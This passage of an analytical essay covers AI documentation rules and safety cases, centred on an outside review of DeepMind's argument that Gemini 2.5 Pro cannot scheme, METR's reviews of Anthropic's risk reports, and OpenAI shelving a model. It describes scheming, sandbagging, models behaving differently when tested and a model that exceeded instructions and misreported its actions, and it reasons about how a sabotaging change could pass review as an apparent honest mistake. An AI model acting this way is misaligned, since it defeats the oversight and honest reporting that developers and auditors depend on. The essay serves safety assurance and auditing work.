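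| Legible | Anyone can read the entry for as long as the firm must keep it | The firm can no longer open the AI tool's files |
| Contemporaneous | The worker records the weight at 10:42, when the scale shows it | An AI fills in the form that evening |
| Original | The firm keeps the scale's printout | The firm keeps only an AI's summary |
| Accurate | The entry is 412.6 grams, the weight the scale showed | The AI enters 410 grams, the weight in the instructions |

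The last row is the most dangerous because 410 grams looks right. Language models are good at supplying the expected value, and a record of expected values cannot reveal a mistake in the batch. A program that copied the number directly from the scale would be safer than a language model or a tired worker.

Purolea's AI wrote instructions for future batches. In its letter, the FDA did not accuse the firm of breaking these principles or allege that the AI had invented measurements from past batches. An AI may reasonably draft an instruction if a competent person checks it, but it should never supply a measurement that nobody took. US rules that predate such tools require one person to prepare and sign each master production record and a second to check and sign it independently, so an AI draft also needs two responsible people.

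### The EU's planned Annex 22

The EU has proposed a stricter approach to AI in drug manufacture. Annex 22, which would become part of its manufacturing guidelines, was open for consultation from July to October 2025. It would allow AI in critical tasks, meaning those that directly affect patients, product quality or data, only if the model does not keep learning in use and always gives the same output for the same input. It would bar generative AI, including language models, from these tasks. For other tasks, qualified staff would have to take responsibility for generative AI's outputs.

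For the permitted models, the draft requires a defined use, independent test data, and acceptance criteria at least as strict as the performance of the process the AI replaces. For example, if human inspectors miss 1 cracked vial in 200, a camera system replacing them should miss no more than that. The AI Act does not give the loan company a comparable minimum standard based on actual performance.

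Purolea's specifications would be a difficult case. They determine whether a drug is good enough to sell, so writing them could count as critical, in which case the draft EU rule would ban using a language model for it. But a model that only suggests a draft has no direct effect if an expert checks every figure. The FDA's approach allows this use and depends on the expert's check. The draft EU rule is safer where experts are rushed or poorly trained, but it could prevent a competent firm from using AI to find gaps in its procedures.

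### Inspection and empty paperwork

The software company could repeat Purolea's mistake under the AI Act if it asked a language model to document its scoring tool and the model described a bias check that nobody had done. The Act does not forbid AI drafting, but the company takes responsibility when it signs the declaration. A tamper-evident log could prove when the description was written, but not that the check took place. Each claim should therefore link to the original test file, with the name of the person who ran the test.

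Critics of documentation rules have strong evidence that a system can have safety records without being safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. It had a safety case, but the official inquiry found that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues studied 32,111 model cards, short documents that describe AI models, and found that developers filled in the training sections most consistently and the limitations and evaluation sections much less often. The cards were voluntary, so legal duties may produce fuller ones, but a complete section can still be wrong. AI makes the problem worse because it can write a convincing risk assessment in minutes, while a proper test may take weeks.

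The Purolea inspection shows that records are useful when someone checks them against reality. Investigators walked through the plant, asked for evidence of tests and found none. Without a duty to keep such evidence, the firm could have claimed that it had tested everything. But the letter did not come until five months after the visit, and the drugs had already reached customers.

For a credit model, the nearest equivalent to a physical inspection is to run the model on applicants whose details differ only in age or address and compare the scores. The AI Act makes this possible. If the documents do not settle whether a system has violated fundamental rights, an equality body can ask the supervising authority to organise a technical test. An authority can also demand changes to a system that complies with every rule but still presents a risk. These powers could make companies take the documentation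 seriously, because they would know that someone might check their figures. But the powers depend on national authorities having the staff to run such tests, and delays in setting up those authorities were one reason for the postponement.

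## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model. The company argued that the model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that six outside reviewers found important gaps in this argument. Several gaps arose because DeepMind had not stated exactly which system it was assessing or where people would use it. The reviewers worked mainly from public documents, whereas METR, a research organisation, saw confidential material when it reviewed similar arguments by Anthropic and could check more.

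### A model with no single mission

Gemini 2.5 Pro has no single mission or operating envelope, which Khlaaf sees as the difficulty in assessing any general-purpose model. People who use it to write software, plan experiments or summarise contracts can each tolerate a different rate of error. A developer could never finish writing a safety case for every use, because people keep finding new ones.

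The developer also knows little about most of the products that contain its model. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) explain that a few companies supply general-purpose models that other firms build into millions of systems. Those firms know their own products but cannot see inside the model, so neither they nor the developer can write a complete safety case alone.

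DeepMind tried to avoid this problem by basing its argument on the model's abilities instead of its uses. If a model cannot do something in any setting, its developer does not need to list the settings. But a model's abilities depend partly on the tools and information that people give it. For example, a model that cannot work out which company is running it does not need to if its instructions name the company.

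### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind considered a risk that researchers call scheming, in which a misaligned model pursues its own aims while hiding what it is doing. They were mainly concerned with a model that works inside an AI company, where it might sabotage code or research, or mislead staff who are making decisions. Their argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without its overseers noticing, and the model would need as much of it as the most skilled humans have. Situational awareness is knowledge of itself and its surroundings that it can put to use, and a basic level would be enough.
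2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of both abilities, so it cannot cause severe harm in this way.

DeepMind based its high threshold for stealth on how companies supervise their employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their employers, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. With this argument, DeepMind does not have to prove that the model's aims are good, which would be much harder.

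A schemer would need both stealth and situational awareness, so DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of them. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has stealth and a 10% chance that it has situational awareness. If these probabilities are independent, the chance that the model has both abilities is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

Barrett and colleagues object that either ability could be enough. A model with stealth but no situational awareness could still be dangerous if its instructions supplied the information it lacked. DeepMind would then have to show that the model lacks both abilities, and the chance that it has at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, if the two are independent. They are probably not independent, because a generally more capable model is likely to be better at both. If they were perfectly correlated, the figure would be 10% whether a dangerous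 model needed both abilities or only one.

### The review and its method

Each reviewer spent about one day a week on the project for three months, for a total of about four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers first read the safety case separately to avoid influencing one another. They also set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, which is Leveson's remedy for confirmation bias.

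The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, developed it with John Rushby, whose work on aircraft software appeared earlier. It divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence, and calls any doubt that could overturn part of the case a defeater. This invented fragment concerns an AI that writes code for a company:

| Part | Example |
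|---|---|
| Claim | No harmful change by the AI reaches the company's product |
| Argument | An engineer must approve every change, and engineers spot the harmful ones |
| Evidence | In a trial, engineers caught all 60 harmful changes hidden among ordinary ones |
| Defeater | Engineers read 10 changes a day in the trial but 100 a day at work |

This defeater undercuts the evidence without showing that the claim is false. A harmful change found in the product would rebut the claim itself. The company could answer the defeater by repeating the trial at 100 changes a day or by limiting engineers to 10 a day. It could also accept the remaining doubt, but would then have to estimate the risk and explain why it is tolerable. Under Assurance 2.0, the case is finished when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

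The reviewers listed 20 defeaters in DeepMind's case. DeepMind had already noted half of them, including the possibility that a model could act too fast for people to supervise. The company still expected its conclusion to hold for the near future, but it neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

### What the safety case left undefined

DeepMind did not say whether its claim covered the model alone or also the tools, memory and monitoring around it. Barrett and colleagues therefore drew their own diagram of a typical system inside an AI company, with 11 parts, including access controls, logs and the people who assign and approve the work. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's tests examined only one of the 11, the language model.

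The safety case did not define "severe harm", and in another paper DeepMind wrote that society should decide which harms are severe. That principle is fair, but nobody can test a claim about severe harm without a threshold. The reviewers drew on a New York law and British government guidance to set a threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

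DeepMind did not state how large a risk it would accept. The reviewers note that engineers typically aim for a failure probability of around 1 in a billion when a system could cause severe harm. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure.

A failure rate may be the wrong kind of target, though. DeepMind claimed that the model lacked an ability, which is closer to Rushby's claim that a program is perfect than to the sign detector's miss rate. The company could instead have stated its confidence in that claim, for example 99%. This would also have resolved an inconsistency in the paper, where DeepMind called the model "almost certainly incapable" in the summary but wrote in a diagram that it "could not" cause severe harm. But the reviewers point out that a model may have an ability only in part. If it can sometimes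 hide its actions, the failure rate is still relevant.

DeepMind wrote that the safety case applied to "internal deployment". This could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes software that billions of people rely on. A faulty change to Android would have very different consequences from a faulty change to an internal research tool.

**The period of validity.** The case covered the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers wanted measurable conditions for ending that coverage early, because a new version could undermine the safety argument before the four months were over. The argument depends on limits to abilities that the developer is constantly trying to improve. Customers want models that plan well and understand people, but better planning could also make a model better at scheming.

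DeepMind described three kinds of sabotage in general terms, but it did not publish a list of hazards with their causes and severity, or an argument that the list was complete. It may have such documents, but the reviewers could not see them.

### How much the tests support the claim

Barrett and colleagues found that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was bad at the tasks it was given, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem, so the reviewers counted all eleven as about three distinct tests.

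The reviewers also criticised DeepMind for not ruling out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model that recognised a test and hid its skill would already have some of the awareness that the test was supposed to detect, so a low score does not prove that the model lacks it. This is a serious objection, but the reviewers go too far in treating the lack of proof against sandbagging as a gap. No behavioural test could provide that proof, so every safety case of this type would fail. It would be fairer to require evidence that sandbagging is unlikely, such as results from determined attempts to draw out hidden abilities or from an examination of the model's internal activity.

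### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

DeepMind's case for the high stealth threshold rests on the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". Barrett and colleagues offer two main counter-examples:

- On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.
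- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The estimated cost in the United Kingdom alone was $2 billion or more.

The Knight Capital loss is less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so by their definition it does not refute the claim. The CrowdStrike incident does refute the claim as written, and it shows why DeepMind needed a narrower one, since an AI could make the same mistake without scheming.

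Nobody at either company was trying to cause harm or hide it, so neither accident directly refutes an argument about covert action. But if a disastrous change can pass ordinary checks by accident, a deliberate copy could pass too, and whoever made it would need little stealth because the change would look like an honest mistake.

However, the accidents people remember are the few mistakes that checks missed. Suppose a company's checks catch 99 out of 100 harmful changes. With thousands of engineers making mistakes, the checks will eventually miss one. A single schemer who relied on luck would on average be caught 99 times before succeeding, which gives colleagues many chances to notice a pattern. To succeed sooner, the schemer would need enough situational awareness to know which change would pass and do great damage. The counter-examples therefore weaken DeepMind's claim about stealth more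 than its claim about awareness. But an AI might get away with more failed attempts than a person would if its colleagues were used to correcting its mistakes.

The reviewers mention a better example in an appendix. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after one of its traders hid unauthorised bets for months. The bets were covert, the loss was far above the $1 billion threshold, and the trader was fairly junior. But he knew the bank's controls well from an earlier job there, so his case also fits DeepMind's view that a schemer needs to understand its surroundings.

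### A research paper or a basis for release

DeepMind made this criticism possible by publishing a precise argument, releasing its tests and listing many of its own doubts. Waymo, by contrast, published only the structure of its safety case. Barrett and colleagues call DeepMind's paper "unusually explicit" and attribute its gaps to the state of the field. They also acknowledge that public criticism could discourage other developers from publishing their safety cases.

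It is unclear whether DeepMind relied on the safety case when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's documentation cites the safety case, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a release decision. If it was only a research exercise, DeepMind had no reason to include a risk target or a full list of hazards. The undefined terms and the weak link between the tests and real use would be problems either way.

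The reviewers do not report any comments from DeepMind on their draft, and it is unclear whether the company has responded publicly since.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had much better access for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), because Anthropic supplied its full report as well as the redacted version. The report concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would autonomously take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low but not negligible.

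In March 2026, METR (2026) reached the same conclusion about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, but found several of the supporting claims weak. The model might have behaved better in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested that they might have missed more.

Two months later, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and cited its own earlier research showing that people answer such surveys unreliably. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". A reviewer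 who saw only the published argument would probably have missed this error. METR also assessed Anthropic's planned changes, but still found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. In March, it had also considered that the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Using this evidence is sensible, but some of it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. In May, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had to rely only on Anthropic's report.

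Access of this kind also depends on the developer's consent. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not used it. Developers can also ask reviewers to leave out confidential details, and the public then has to guess how much those details matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, addresses this by stating that, except where noted, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions.

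### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The company had planned to launch it in October. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that, in tests, the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then inaccurately describe what it had done.

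A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, even though it had reached the company's published "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company had expanded its safety testing and paused some internal work on that model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company released it with stronger protections against harmful hacking. This difference may be reasonable, because a developer can restrict a dangerous skill, but it is harder to know whether the restrictions are working if the model misreports its own actions.

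The cancellation is good evidence that test results can stop a release at OpenAI. But the press accounts do not give the score that GPT-6.1 Astra needed or how far it fell short. OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so it is unclear whether the company set the required score before it saw the results. DeepMind's safety case does not provide similar evidence about DeepMind, because nobody outside the company knows which decision it affected, if any.

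OpenAI also needed much less evidence to cancel a release than DeepMind needed to show that its model was incapable of severe harm. A model that has given a thousand honest answers may still deceive, and a single deceptive answer would prove that it can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

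Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not make that decision. His objection matters most when a company decides that its own model has passed, since it profits from the release. An outside body could take over such decisions only if it could examine the system properly, which few auditors can do.

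### Auditors' access to whole systems

Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that proposed, carried out or reviewed audits of how an AI system's parts work together, with one another or with their surroundings. They compared these with audits in aviation, where an independent auditor follows a recognised standard and tests the whole system. The 58 had to look beyond the model to be included, but most fell short in other ways:

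- Nearly three-quarters relied on auditors inside the organisation.
- More than half did not specify who the auditor was.
- Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.
- About two-thirds only proposed a method and did not apply an existing one.

Limited access explains much of this. The data, the model and the finished product often belong to different companies, but only about a quarter of the documents described outside suppliers being directly involved. In an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, partners had supplied some of the data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine. Trade secrets need not prevent access. Davis and colleagues point to an international programme for auditing medical device makers, in which regulators have full access to the systems they audit.

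The situation may have improved since the researchers searched the databases in November 2024. DeepMind published its safety case and METR reviewed Anthropic's reports after that date, and academic databases can miss audits by companies. But METR's reviews concern the models' developers, so they do not show what happens when another firm connects the same model to hospital records or a payment system.

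Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers let trusted reviewers run their own tests, read logs and watch the monitoring system operate. If a developer cannot allow this, it should at least supply a description of the system, sample logs and examples of near misses. It should also say when it is withholding evidence and explain how the argument relies on it.

Reviews must also be faster if they are to affect a release. DeepMind's safety case covered four months from May 2025, but the outside review did not appear until April 2026. Six people working full time could do four person-months of review in about three weeks, although they would need more time to question the developer and check its answers. A developer could shorten the wait by giving reviewers the system description and the planned argument while it is still testing the model.
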